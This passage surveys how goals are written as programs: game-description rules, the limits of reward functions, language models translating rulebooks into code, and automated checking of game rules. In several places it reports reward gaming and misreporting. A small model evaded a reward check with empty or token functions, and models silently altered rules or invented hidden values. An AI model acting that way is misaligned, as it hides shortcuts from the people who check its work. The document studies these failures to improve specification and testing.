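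For every goal, participants wrote a description and listed how many points each achievement was worth. They then recorded at least six attempts and scored these themselves. Gemini, a language model, drafted the programs. The researchers checked and corrected the drafts but do not report how many needed correcting. The programs are written in a smaller version of the earlier language, which keeps the operators `once`, `at-end` and `then`.

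The researchers could check the programs against the points that participants gave their own attempts. This check is stronger than the one in the bedroom study because it can also expose a program that is too lenient, such as one that gives 10 points to a shot the participant scored 0. It still covers only the shots that the participant tried, so two different programs could agree on all six.

A short description can also omit rules that appear in the list of points. One participant's goal was to lift the ball over the conveyor and into the bin, but the list adds a 5-point penalty for hitting the portal. Another participant's list omits part of the description, which requires the ball to reach the bin through both portals. The list only gives 5 points for landing in the bin, so a translator who relied on it alone would reward a direct shot. An example of a direct shot, scored by the participant,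 would help to settle what they meant.

Participants learned something about their goals by pursuing them. After their attempts, they tended to rate goals that needed a precise shot as more difficult than other goals. Their ratings before the attempts did not show this pattern.

The researchers also tested whether the programs could reveal what a player was trying to do. Given several people's goals for the same level and one person's attempts, the method has to pick the goal that person had invented. Because each attempt is a single shot, the computer can try all 36,000 combinations of power and angle and score each one under every goal. It smooths these scores, so that a near miss gets some credit, and converts them into probabilities that a player with that goal would choose each shot. If all candidate goals are equally likely beforehand, the probability of goal g given the attempts d₁,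 …, d_M is

P(g | d₁, …, d_M) ∝ P(d₁ | g) × … × P(d_M | g)

The method picks the goal with the highest value. Davidson and colleagues tested it on 354 of the goals, leaving out those with too few attempts or successes. It did substantially better than chance for every number of candidate goals from two to eight. With four candidates, it beat chance on every version of every level.

The programs therefore contain information about what people were trying to do, but even an inaccurate program can be enough to pick the right goal from a short list. If a translator forgot the penalty for hitting the portal, for example, the program would still fit that participant's shots at the bin better than the goal of touching every conveyor belt.

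## Intentions that game rules leave out

The invented games give a favourable picture of what programs can express, partly because Davidson and colleagues left out games that needed too much subjective interpretation. Many everyday requests would have been left out for the same reason. The table lists six kinds of intention that are hard to write as rules, with a rule an author might try for each.

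| Kind of intention | Example | A rule an author might write | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague predicate | "Leave the room tidy" | No toys on the floor | A heap of toys on the bed |
| Subjective judgement | "Build a beautiful tower" | At least five blocks in alternating colours | A tower that the person finds ugly |
| Abstract goal | "Do well in school" | A high grade average | Choosing only easy courses |
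| Unstated side condition | "Put the ball in the bin" (without breaking anything) | The ball is in the bin at the end | A broken vase |
| Manner and spirit of play | "Bounce the ball off the wall and catch it" | The ball leaves the hand, touches the wall and returns | Standing against the wall and letting the ball brush it |
| Goal that changes with learning | "Get better at climbing" | Climb the hardest grade possible | Chasing grades after they stop mattering to the climber |

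"Tidy" is vague, but people agree about the clear cases. Whoever writes the rules can set a limit for borderline cases, such as three objects on the floor, that most people could accept. No limit would work for "beautiful", because two people can disagree about the same tower even when both understand the word. Davidson and colleagues suggest that listeners may form different representations of the same sentence. If so, a goal no longer corresponds to a single program.

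The goal "do well in school" doesn't specify an event that a program could detect. Grades are easy to detect, but rewarding them can change what a student does. In *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, the podcast host Yascha Mounk argues that when good students get an A in every course, a single C-minus badly lowers their average, so hard courses become too risky to take.

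### What the player accepts

The philosopher Bernard Suits proposed an analysis of games that helps to explain why manner and spirit are hard to write down. Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, identifies these parts:

- The *pre-lusory goal* (from the Latin *ludus*, game) is a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a golf ball being in a hole.
- The *constitutive rules* forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as placing the ball in the hole by hand.
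- The *lusory attitude* is the player's acceptance of those rules just because they make the activity possible.

In short, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

A GDL program can contain the goal in its `goal` lines and the constitutive rules in its `legal` lines. Suits describes the inventor of a game as drawing a line between permitted and prohibited means. An inventor who draws it too tightly might put the finish line off the track and forbid runners to leave the track. A computer can detect that mistake, because no legal sequence of moves reaches the goal. If the inventor draws the line too loosely, as in the wall game, the program still runs and players can still win, so detecting the mistake requires someone who knows what the game was supposed to make difficult.

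A program that encodes a game's rules cannot contain the player's attitude toward them. Suits imagines two travellers, Smith and Jones, who are both going from A to C and are forbidden to take the fastest route, through B. Smith wants to hear a concert at C and would like to get the rule revoked. Jones, who is racing someone to C without going through B, wants the rule kept. If we ignore the other racer, one program describes both journeys. The travellers differ only in whether they would want the rule removed, which would make Smith's trip easier but leave Jones without a game. Adding a fact such as `accepts(jones, rules)` would not help, since the interpreter would process it as just another string of characters.

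An earlier paper, *What Is a Game?* (Suits, 1967), shows that the form of the rules doesn't reveal the attitude either. In one example, Professor Snooze is asleep beside a man-eating plant, and a rescuer tries to save him without walking on the grass. In a second version, the danger is a murderer, and the rescuer tries to save Snooze without killing anyone. Both goals have the form "reach this state without breaking that rule", but Suits thinks that the first rescue looks like a game and that the second is a moral matter. Code for the two goals would not show this difference, although someone simplifying the program later could reasonably drop the rule about the grass but not the rule about killing.

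Writing a prohibition as a penalty can make the forbidden act worth doing. Suits notes that breaking a rule in hockey and taking the fixed penalty is sometimes good tactics. If an author writes "don't break the vase" as a loss of 10 points, a robot trying to maximize its score should break the vase if doing so earns 11 points.

Suits also argues that a cheat cannot win. A poker player who hits an opponent over the head and takes the money has more money, but has not won it at poker. At a real table, a program that counted only the money would record the attacker as the winner, so it would give the right result only among people who were already willing to follow the rules of poker. This problem does not arise in a GDL simulation, where illegal moves are impossible.

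### Clear values inside and outside games

In *How Twitter Gamifies Communication*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that games are satisfying partly because their values are clear. Players know what to aim for, how much each thing is worth and, at the end, how well they did. Ordinary life has no common scale for comparing a day's work with taking one's children to the aquarium. A game designer can create a scale for a game's goals because those goals are artificial, and players drop them when the game ends.

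Adding points to an ordinary activity is different, because people already have reasons for doing it. Nguyen argues that the points increase motivation by replacing those reasons with a simpler target, which changes the activity. When Disney introduced leaderboards for its hospitality workers, productivity rose, but so did injuries. Nguyen allows that the replacement may be harmless where the goal was already simple, as it possibly is in learning a language.

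In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes the more serious form of this. Value capture happens when a person or group with rich or still developing values meets a simplified version of them and lets that version dominate their decisions without adapting it. Nguyen's main evidence is a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* ranked the schools, applicants compared their different missions and had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most applicants relied on the ranking, and most schools gave up their distinctive missions. The schools may simply have been responding to incentives, since they lost donations and applicants when their rank fell. Applicants had incentives too, because employers read the rankings, but Espeland and Sauder report that most applicants seemed to care about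 rank for its own sake.

People can use a score without being captured by it. Someone can count steps for the sake of their health, ask after a few months whether they feel better, and then change the target. Trying to advance up rock climbing's difficulty scale made Nguyen miserable, so Nguyen changed the goal to climbing elegant routes with as much control as possible. A program written at the start could not have included that goal, because Nguyen did not have it yet. Very clear values can also make such discoveries less likely. In a talk summary for the Royal Institute of Philosophy, Nguyen argues that they narrow people's attention and make it seem that there is nothing left to learn about what they value.

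A person who counts steps can check the count against the wider aim of being healthy. A learning algorithm trained with a reward program receives only the reward, so its designer must check whether the reward matches the intended goal.

The best reply in favour of explicit scoring is that we should compare a score with the available alternatives, not with perfection. Mounk says the SAT, an American university admissions test, is somewhat discriminatory but much less so than personal statements, which rich families can pay to improve. Mounk names no particular study for this. The example of recommendation letters is more persuasive. Letters for American graduate programmes describe a student at length, but Mounk says the important information is often the choice between "recommend", "strongly recommend" and "enthusiastically recommend" in the last line. Without an explicit score, this wording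 has become a hidden one that outsiders may not know how to read.

Nguyen accepts part of this reply. An explicit rule lets different people reach the same result in the same case, which is why the law often uses the age of 18 as a proxy for maturity. Many philosophers go further and hold that people can legitimately quantify value-laden concepts if the choices involved match stakeholders' values. Ohnesorge (2025) describes a growing consensus around this view in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, but thinks its supporters have not justified its basic premise.

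The reply is strong for reinforcement learning, which needs some kind of score. A written reward at least lets people see what they are disputing. But comparing a measure with its alternatives can excuse a very poor one. In an interview for Science Friday's *We're All Being Played By Metrics* (2026), Nguyen recalls meeting engineers who were building art-making AI and measured good art by Netflix viewing hours. When Nguyen objected, they offered to switch to any better large-scale measure, but Nguyen doubted that one existed. If none does, viewing hours may be the best measure available, but that does not make them a measure of good art. The engineers could have described their goal as holding people's attention.

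### Contracts that nobody can finish

Side conditions such as "without breaking anything" are usually easy to write once somebody has thought of them, but there are so many that it is hard to think of them all. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this problem with one that economists and lawyers have studied for decades. In theory, an employer could write a *complete contingent contract*, which specifies what the worker receives for every action in every state of the world. A reward function is supposed to do the same for a robot.

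Real contracts are incomplete partly because people cannot foresee every circumstance, and because thinking through and drafting the clauses takes time and money. Some events are impossible to observe, prove to a court or describe unambiguously. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a court decide when more is known.

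A small game can avoid this problem. The tree version of the ball game is, in effect, a complete contract, because it gives a payoff for every possible ending. That was feasible only because the author decided in advance what could happen. If someone uses the same payoff in a real room, the room may contain a vase that the game's states do not include.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room. One day a vase stands in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks around it, because contracts have *implied terms* as well as written ones. If the worker broke the vase, a court might award damages, the employer might fire the worker, other people might criticise, and the worker might feel guilty. Both sides know this when they make the agreement, so the employer can safely leave a great deal out. A robot rewarded only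 for moving boxes has just the written terms.

Adding a list of norms to the reward would not solve the problem, because norms depend heavily on context. Breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but it may not be if the patients believe the vase is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that a robot will need to predict what a community would judge to be wrong, and to give those judgements weight in its choices. Both abilities are necessary, because a robot that predicted everyone's anger perfectly would still break the vase if its reward did not depend on that prediction.

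They also draw on economics to argue that rewarding everything measurable can be a mistake. Paying teachers by test scores may lead them to neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, someone who wants a robot to tidy quickly and carefully, but can measure only speed, may get better results by not rewarding speed.

### Three proposed repairs

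Davidson and colleagues suggest representing subjective and abstract goals with a probability distribution over programs instead of a single program, but they have not tested this. Suppose, for example, that "tidy" has three plausible readings, and a robot can either put the toys in the bin or return them to their usual shelves.

| Reading of "tidy" | Probability | Score for using the bin | Score for using the shelves |
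|---|---|---|---|
| All toys are in the bin | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing is on the floor | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything is in its usual place | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If the robot maximises the average score, the distribution adds nothing, because a single program could return the same averages, 0.8 and 0.5. Keeping the readings separate lets the robot ask which one is right before it acts. It can then always score 1, which raises its average score by 0.2. Asking would not settle a disagreement between two owners, since each could give a different answer.

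An author can still test each program separately, but it becomes harder to show that the whole specification is wrong. Even if the owner wanted the toys on the shelves, a score of 0.8 for the bin doesn't break any rule, because it correctly reflects the probabilities. If all three programs leave out the vase, their average leaves it out too.

Another repair is to leave part of the rule to a person's judgment, as a contract can leave a decision to a court. A payoff rule could contain the condition `judge(tidy)`, and the interpreter would pause until somebody answered. The judge can consider the vase, or an urgent reason for breaking it, even though the rule's author thought of neither.

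A person who needed ten seconds to judge each shot would take 100 hours to score all 36,000 shots for one goal in the physics game. People also disagree, as the ratings of human-likeness showed, so replaying the same attempt may give a different score. A checking program could confirm that the game always ends by trying both answers each time the rules call for a judgement, but it could not confirm that the robot earns 100 only when the room is tidy, because the rules no longer define "tidy".

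A language model could answer the same question faster and more cheaply. It could also supply some of the common knowledge about vases that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted robots to consult. But the rule would then depend on the model's criteria, which nobody can read in the program. Names would also matter. In GDL, replacing `tidy` with `dax` throughout doesn't change how the rules work, but a language model asked whether a room is "dax" has little basis for an answer. Anyone checking the rules would have to test the wording of the question as well as the logic around it.

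An author can make the scores repeatable by fixing the model version and storing its answers, but the scores may still be wrong. For example, in the trotting experiment, the video model barely distinguished two methods that the simulator's measurements showed to be very different. Training makes such mistakes more dangerous because the optimiser moves towards any behaviour the model rates highly, even by mistake. People would therefore still need to judge some attempts, especially those with the highest scores.

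## Translating written rules into code with language models

A language model can write a specification as well as judge the results. Gemini drafted the reward programs for the physics game described earlier, and other researchers have asked language models to translate whole rulebooks. The result is a *code world model*, a program that a language model writes to simulate a game or another environment. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) contrasts this method with asking a language model to predict the result of each move. Code gives the same answer every time, and people can read it, replay it and test it. They still have to check whether it matches the rules, usually by comparing it with examples of play.

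### From rulebook to program

At Google DeepMind, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a text description of a game and five recorded games in which the players chose their moves at random. Gemini had to write Python functions for the legal moves, the state after each move, what each player observes and what reward each player gets. For the ball game in GDL, the core of such a program could look like this:

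```
def legal_actions(state):
    if state["step"] == 5:
        return []
    return ["wait", "drop" if state["ball"] == "hand" else "grab"]

def apply_action(state, action):
    places = {"grab": "hand", "drop": "bin"}
    ball = places.get(action, state["ball"])
    return {"ball": ball, "step": state["step"] + 1}

def reward(state):
    return 100 if state["step"] == 5 and state["ball"] == "bin" else 0
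```

The system then turns each step of the recordings into *unit tests*, small checks that compare the program's output with what happened. If the robot dropped the ball on its second move, the tests would include these:

```
state = {"ball": "hand", "step": 2}
assert legal_actions(state) == ["wait", "drop"]
assert apply_action(state, "drop") == {"ball": "bin", "step": 3}
```

When a test fails, the system sends the code to Gemini for repair, along with the error message. It keeps several versions of the program and chooses partly at random which to repair next, favouring versions that pass many tests or have had few repairs. It stops when a version passes every test or after about 500 calls to Gemini. The finished program only simulates the game, so a search algorithm chooses each move by using the program to try 1,000 possible continuations.

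This works well for ordinary mistakes. Suppose Gemini's code leaves out the rule that the robot can take the ball back out of the bin. In half of all random games, the ball is in the bin before the last move, and a recording of any such game would expose the mistake. The chance that none of the five recordings exposes it is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

The wording of error messages also matters. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model drafted executable rules from policy sentences. Its first repair of a faulty draft worked in 5 of 10 runs when the error message stated only that a semicolon was expected, and in all 10 when the message named the fix.

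The text and the recordings describe the game separately, and the tests come only from the recordings. Lehrach and colleagues' text for Backgammon includes optional rules for doubling the stakes, but their version of the game records only who won. Their text for a new chess variant doesn't describe any way to draw, but over a third of the games between the system and a player using the true code were draws. Gemini had to learn from the recordings, or guess, which parts of the text applied and which rules were missing from it.

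### Results on ten games

Lehrach and colleagues tested the system on ten two-player games, five in which both players see everything and five in which some information is hidden. Four of the games were new, so Gemini could not have seen code for them. The researchers checked the finished programs against 10,000 transitions from 100 further matches, in which some players moved at random and others searched ahead using the true code.

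The programs for the five fully visible games were correct or very nearly so. Four made no mistakes on the held-out transitions, and the Backgammon programs got about 7 in 10,000 wrong. Games with hidden information were harder. They also need an *inference function*, which takes what one player has seen and proposes a full history of play, including the hidden parts, that could have led to it. These are the averages when the recordings revealed the hidden information afterwards:

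| Game | Transition tests passed in training | Held-out transition tests passed | Held-out inference tests passed | Calls to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 4.4 |
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 6 |
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of War (new) | 100% | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 78.2% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 |

The language model used up its whole budget without producing code for gin rummy that passed the tests. Lehrach and colleagues suspect the cause was the game's scoring, in which players declare sets of cards, add cards to each other's sets, count what is left and check for special bonuses.

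The system did at least as well as Gemini choosing its own moves in nine of the ten games, all except Hand of War. But some of its wins had little to do with strategy, because players had to work out which moves were legal and forfeited the game if they tried an illegal one. All 200 of the system's wins at Backgammon were forfeits by Gemini, as were 189 of its 200 wins at the chess variant. Connect Four and the enlarged tic-tac-toe give better evidence of strong play, because the system won 382 of 400 games at these two and only three of those wins were forfeits.

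The system's "win" at gin rummy is the weakest, because Gemini forfeited 99% of its games when moving second and all of them when moving first. The average scores in every gin rummy pairing equal exactly 123 points times the difference between the two players' forfeit rates, so finished games did not affect the averages. Against a player with the true code, the system forfeited 94% of its games.

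### Passing every test with the wrong game

In a harder version of the experiment, the recordings contained only what one player saw and did, so the researchers could no longer test whether the program moved correctly from one hidden state to the next. Instead, they replayed the inference function's proposed history through the program and checked whether it reproduced what the player had seen. They also checked that random games ran to the end without crashing.

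For Bargaining, the inference functions passed 100% of these tests in training and 67% on held-out games. The training data was five games of random offers, while the held-out games included players who searched ahead. One likely reason for the drop is that random players rarely bargain sensibly, so more purposeful negotiation could reach situations that the training games did not contain.

Even the 67% may be too high. In Bargaining, two players divide a pool of three kinds of item, and each knows only what the items are worth to themselves. One of the published programs assumes that the opponent always values the three kinds at 3, 3 and 4, and a code comment gives reproducibility as the reason. Gemini made these numbers up. No test could detect this, in training or afterwards, because a player never sees the opponent's values. The program that Gemini wrote with access to the hidden information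 lists possible setups of the game, and in nearly all of them the whole pool is worth 10 to each player. With the invented values, a pool with three items of the first kind and one of each other kind would be worth 16 to the opponent.

A search algorithm that uses this program plans against an imaginary opponent. When the system lacked the hidden information, its average payoff against Gemini fell from about 8.9 to 7.1, although the invented values may explain only part of the drop.

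The text could not have prevented the error, because it contains no rules that a program could follow or break. It says that bargaining, unlike a board game, has no fixed rules, and it recommends patience and a respectful tone. It never mentions the three kinds of item or the ten-turn limit. The recordings and the required format of the functions were therefore the only real specification.

### Rules that the recordings miss

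A rule can also escape the tests because it rarely applies. If it affects a fraction r of random games, the chance that N recordings all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, multiplies this by the cost of not knowing the rule, to estimate the expected harm:

expected harm = (drop in win rate) × (1 − r)ᴺ

To test the idea, Aguilar Martín added a rule to DeepMind's chess variant that gives the win to the player with more pieces if the game reaches 100 moves. This rule decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players, who are better at avoiding defeat. A sample of 40 recorded random games has a 36% chance of including none decided by the rule, and a sample of five has an 88% chance. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 180 games.

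A hand-written program that lacked only this rule won 40.4% of its games against the true program, compared with 49.5% for the true program against itself. Yet it gave the right answer in at least 98% of the states the search visited. Its few errors had a large effect because they occurred in the states that decided games.

Aguilar Martín then had GPT-5.4-mini write the programs from a text with the rule deliberately left out. In 10 of the 20 runs, at least one recording showed the rule deciding a game, and none of those programs ever passed all its tests. The recordings showed that something was missing, but the model did not identify it, even when given more examples. In the other 10 runs, 9 programs passed every test but then won only 34.5% of their games. When the text included the rule, all 20 programs passed and won 47.1%.

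In these experiments, the model was good at translating the rules it was given but poor at discovering a missing one. An author who suspects a gap in the text should therefore write the missing rule down instead of hoping the model will infer it from examples, though this is easy only if the author knows what is missing.

Recordings of competent play can also catch errors that random play misses. In Beacon, another of Aguilar Martín's games, a deliberately faulty inference function passed all 8,156 checks from random play and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random recordings with a game by a competent player exposed the fault.

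Producing either kind of recording requires a correct program. Researchers have one for chess or poker and can use it to study how well translation works. Someone who has just invented a goal does not have one. They would have to think of the rare cases themselves and make up the examples by hand, as the participants in the physics game did when they scored their own shots.

### Which rules models get wrong

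In *Boardwalk*, Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) gave language models only the text of the rules, with no recordings and no chance to repair mistakes. They chose 12 board games, from tic-tac-toe and chess to little-known ones such as Kharebga, and disguised them so that the models would have to rely on the rules. Tic-tac-toe, for example, became "Peridot", with the marks A and V. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o each coded every game three times, once freely and twice to fit a standard framework, producing 108 programs.

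The researchers then played the games by hand. They found no errors in 39% of the programs and could not play 24% at all. Claude did best, with 20 of its 36 programs free of errors and none unplayable. These models are now well out of date, so the kinds of mistake are more informative than the rates. The counts below combine the results for all three models, and a program can appear in more than one row.

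| Type of error | Programs affected, out of 108 |
|---|---|
| Allows illegal moves or forbids legal ones | 34 |
| Ends wrongly or names the wrong winner | 29 |
| Gets captures, promotions or other effects wrong | 21 |
| Has a programming error that stops it running | 17 |
| Sets up the board wrongly | 15 |
| Does not fit the framework | 12 |
| Gets the order of turns wrong | 11 |

In games where players first place their pieces and then capture their opponent's, such as nine men's morris, several programs by DeepSeek and GPT-4o ended the game after the first move because the opponent had no pieces on the board. The programs literally applied the rule "a player with no pieces left has lost." That wording is reasonable, and people understand that the rule does not apply before the second player has had a turn.

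In checkers, most programs ignored the rule that a player who can capture must do so. Like the lenient programs in the bedroom study, these programs can go unnoticed if the tester makes only legal moves. The unit tests in DeepMind's system would catch the mistake once a recording contained a possible capture, because they compare the full list of legal moves.

Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have been unclear where most of the programs made the same mistake. For each of these rules, at least one program was correct, so the text was not impossible to follow. But if many models misinterpret a sentence in the same way, rewriting it may be a better remedy than using a better model.

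Language models can also depart from a text by correcting an apparent error in it. Świechowski and colleagues asked models to work out the next state of a trading game written in GDL. The rules make a player lose goods after buying something else, but the models kept those goods in the next state. The loss looks like the result of a forgotten persistence rule, so the models' answers may match what the author intended. But the models didn't mention the correction, which someone checking the rules for errors would have wanted to know about.

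### Teaching small models to write games

DeepMind's system relies on a large model and sometimes hundreds of calls. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, tried to teach the same skill to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model small enough to run on a laptop, so that it could write a game in one attempt. They collected 30 games, trained the model on 23 and tested it on the other 7. The model first imitated correct programs and then learned by reinforcement, with a reward that combined four kinds of check:

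| Check | Weight in the reward | Before training | After training | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code compiles and has the required functions | 0.15 | 77.5% | 86.3% | 98.4% |
| Random play runs properly, for example without crashes | 0.25 | 70.2% | 75.1% | 84.6% |
| The program agrees with about five short scenarios based on the rules | 0.30 | 8.5% | 14.4% | 33.8% |
| Inferred histories reproduce what a player saw | 0.30 | 3.3% | 5.3% | 14.0% |

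The first two checks test the program's form, and the third comes closest to testing its meaning. Training improved the average score on all four checks, but the trained model still failed most of the scenarios. For gin rummy, GPT-4o's programs scored 100% on the first check and 0% on the third, so checking only whether the code compiled and ran would give a designer a very misleading picture of these programs.

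The reward is itself a specification, and the small model often got around the hardest part by writing an inference function that just returned an empty list. Serapio and colleagues added a penalty for this, but some later programs returned only the last action, with a comment that the full logic was too difficult.

A larger language model generated the scenarios from the rules, and Serapio and colleagues warn that the scenarios may be wrong or incomplete. If that model misinterprets a rule, a correct program scores lower, and training pushes the small model towards the same mistake.

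Hidden information creates another way to cheat. An inference function with access to the opponent's cards would reproduce every observation perfectly. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) therefore check automatically that such functions do not access hidden information before they test how well the functions work. Serapio and colleagues' checks do not yet cover this kind of leak.

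### Translating there and back

All these tests compare a program with examples of play. Another approach is to translate in both directions and check what meaning is lost. In *Real-Time World Crafting*, Drake and Dong (2025) built a game in which players invent magic spells by describing them. A language model translates each description into a small domain-specific language made up of components such as `projectile`, `element` and `homing`. The models nearly always produced valid scripts, partly because the system repairs small mistakes, so validity was weak evidence that a spell did what the player wanted.

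Drake and Dong therefore generated 30 random spell scripts and had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe each one in four ways: as a story or in technical language, and briefly or in detail. A language model then had to rebuild the script from the description alone. Among other things, they measured the overlap between the two scripts, which is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, the script for "a controllable wind pixie that warps me when I call" has five components: a projectile, an element, a control, a trigger and a teleport. If the rebuilt script has only the first three, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

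Technical descriptions raised the overlap by 0.13 compared with stories, and short descriptions lowered it by 0.11 compared with detailed ones. Scripts with more nested spells were harder to rebuild accurately. People who want a predictable result may therefore have to describe their goals in a way that does not come naturally.

The overlap misses differences that leave the components unchanged, such as a pixie that flies ten times too fast. The researchers' other measure, which counts the edits needed to turn one script into the other, can detect such a change. A poor score does not show whether Gemini left something out of the description or the second model misread it.

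The larger limitation is that the round trip starts from a script, in which the goal is already precise, so the test measures how well words preserve that goal. A player starts with an idea, may not yet have decided how fast the pixie flies, and has no original script to compare with the result.

For games that have both a rulebook and a program, researchers can use a similar method to check one against the other. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), which tests language models on automatically composed games, a model from a different family rebuilt each game from its rulebook alone, and the researchers compared the result with the original program. Most mismatches were mistakes in the rebuilding, so somebody had to sort through many false alarms, but two exposed new faults in the text. One rulebook described a discard pile as face-up although only the player who discards a card learns what it is, and another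 referred to a "top card" without defining it. Running the original program could not have revealed either fault, because the program was working as designed.

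## Checking game rules by machine

Testing against recorded games can expose a wrong rule only if a recorded game uses that rule. Model checking needs no recordings and covers every state that play can reach. Someone writes a property, such as "the game always ends", in a formal language, and a program called a model checker checks whether it holds. In *Automated Verification of State Sequence Invariants in General Game Playing*, Haufe, Schiffel and Thielscher report that game authors often write rules that are valid GDL but do not describe the intended game. In one case, nobody noticed the problems until players used the description at the 2006 AAAI competition.

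### Well-formed games

General game playing competitions are supposed to use only well-formed games. *Model Checking in General Game Playing* (Sadanand, 2017) gives three conditions for a well-formed game, following the 2008 version of the GDL specification. Small changes to the ball game can violate each condition.

| Condition | Requirement | A change to the ball game that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
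| Termination | Every sequence of legal moves reaches an end | End the game when the ball is in the bin, with no time limit |
| Playability | Until the game ends, every player always has a legal move | Forbid waiting, and allow grabbing only from the floor |
| Winnability | For each player, some sequence of legal moves ends with 100 points for that player | End the game at `step(2)` instead of `step(5)` |

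Without a time limit, the robot can wait forever. Random test games would probably miss this, because a robot that moves at random eventually puts the ball in the bin. In the playability example, a robot that grabs and drops the ball has no legal move at step 3. In the last example, the robot needs two moves but gets only one.

The table defines *weak winnability*, which lets all the players cooperate. A game is *strongly winnable* if at least one player can force a win whatever the others do. Tic-tac-toe is weakly winnable, because either player can win if the other plays badly, but it is not strongly winnable.

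Despite the names, a strongly winnable game is not always weakly winnable. Suppose the author adds a guard to the ball game but forgets a rule giving the guard 100. The robot can still force a win, so the game is strongly winnable. But weak winnability requires that every player can win, and the guard cannot. Competition games must be weakly winnable, and single-player competition games must be strongly winnable.

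Sadanand's list allows a player's goal value to fall during play. This does no harm, because only the value in the final state counts. A condition forbidding such drops would exclude the ball game, where the robot's value drops from 100 to 0 if it takes the ball out of the bin, and tic-tac-toe, where the loser's value drops from 50 to 0 on the last move.

### Translating a game for a model checker

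In *Model Checking GDL through MOCHA*, Ruan, van der Hoek and Wooldridge built a translator from GDL to the input language of MOCHA, an existing model checker. The method first removes variables by writing out each rule once for every combination of their values, so a tic-tac-toe rule about marking any cell becomes nine rules. The resulting description defines a finite model, which records the facts true in each state and the state that follows each combination of moves.

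In MOCHA's language, a system consists of modules that control different variables. The translator creates a module for each player and another for a game master. A player's module controls only a record of that player's latest move, and the game master computes everything else. The record must be of the move just made, because a state that recorded the move a player was about to make would have only one possible successor, and the checker could not compare alternative moves.

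Ruan and colleagues write the properties in *alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL). Its main operator, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, means that the players in the group C have a strategy that guarantees what follows, whatever the other players do. If the group is empty, the property must hold however everyone plays. Termination is then

⟨⟨⟩⟩ ◇ terminal

In words: however everyone plays, the game eventually ends. Strong winnability for tic-tac-toe is

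⟨⟨x⟩⟩ ◇ win(x) ∨ ⟨⟨o⟩⟩ ◇ win(o)

In words: x has a strategy that guarantees a win for x, or o has a strategy that guarantees a win for o. For weak winnability, both players go inside the brackets and "and" replaces "or":

⟨⟨x, o⟩⟩ ◇ win(x) ∧ ⟨⟨x, o⟩⟩ ◇ win(o)

The formula for strong winnability differs slightly from the definition used for the first AAAI competition, which required a *sequence* of moves by one player rather than a strategy. A strategy can depend on what other players do. Suppose a guard closes one of two bins and the robot then chooses which bin to drop the ball into. The robot can always win by choosing the open bin, but no sequence of moves fixed in advance guarantees a win.

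The main case study was tic-tac-toe, on a 1.8 GHz dual-core computer with 2 GB of memory.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| It is x's turn exactly when x may not pass | Holds | 0.3 seconds |
| Playability | Holds | 0.4 seconds |
| Once x has won, the game stays over and x stays the winner | Holds | 2 seconds |
| Strong winnability | Fails | 23 seconds |
| Weak winnability | Holds | 4 minutes 1 second |
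| Termination | Holds | 4 minutes 49 seconds |

All six answers are correct, including the failure, since neither player can force a win at tic-tac-toe. But even though the game has only about 5,000 states, Ruan and colleagues had to tag descriptions by hand to limit the number of variables.

They checked the translator's design and compared MOCHA's answers with known facts about the games, but they did not prove that the translator preserves the meaning of a game. They acknowledge that a wrong answer would not show whether the fault was in the game description or in the translator.

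### Why no checker works for every game

Even a faster computer could not check every game, because GDL can express any computation. Bonnet and Saffidine show in *On the Complexity of General Game Playing* how to write a game that simulates any given Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, and follows a finite table of instructions. In the game, facts record the symbols on the tape, the machine's position and its internal state. Each move carries out one instruction. The game ends when the machine stops, and the player gets 100 if the machine accepts its input and 0 if it rejects it.

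The tape is the hard part, because a game description is finite. These rules provide an endless supply of cells:

```
init(access(zero))
next(access(X)) :- true(access(X))
next(access(incr(X))) :- true(access(X))
```

The game starts with a single cell called `zero`. After one move there is also `incr(zero)`, after two moves `incr(incr(zero))`, and so on. Every state contains finitely many facts, but their number can grow without limit as the game continues.

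If the Turing machine is deterministic, the player has one legal move at each step, and the game ends exactly when the machine halts. A checker that could decide termination for every GDL game could therefore decide whether any Turing machine halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Winnability is similarly undecidable because the player can win only if the machine accepts. So no program can determine, for every valid GDL description, whether the game is well-formed.

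Some real games have the same problem. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) construct a position in the trading card game Magic: The Gathering in which every remaining move is forced and the first player wins if and only if a given Turing machine halts. The construction uses tournament-legal decks and doesn't depend on luck or hidden cards. Predicting the winner from such positions is therefore undecidable.

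### A restriction that makes checking possible

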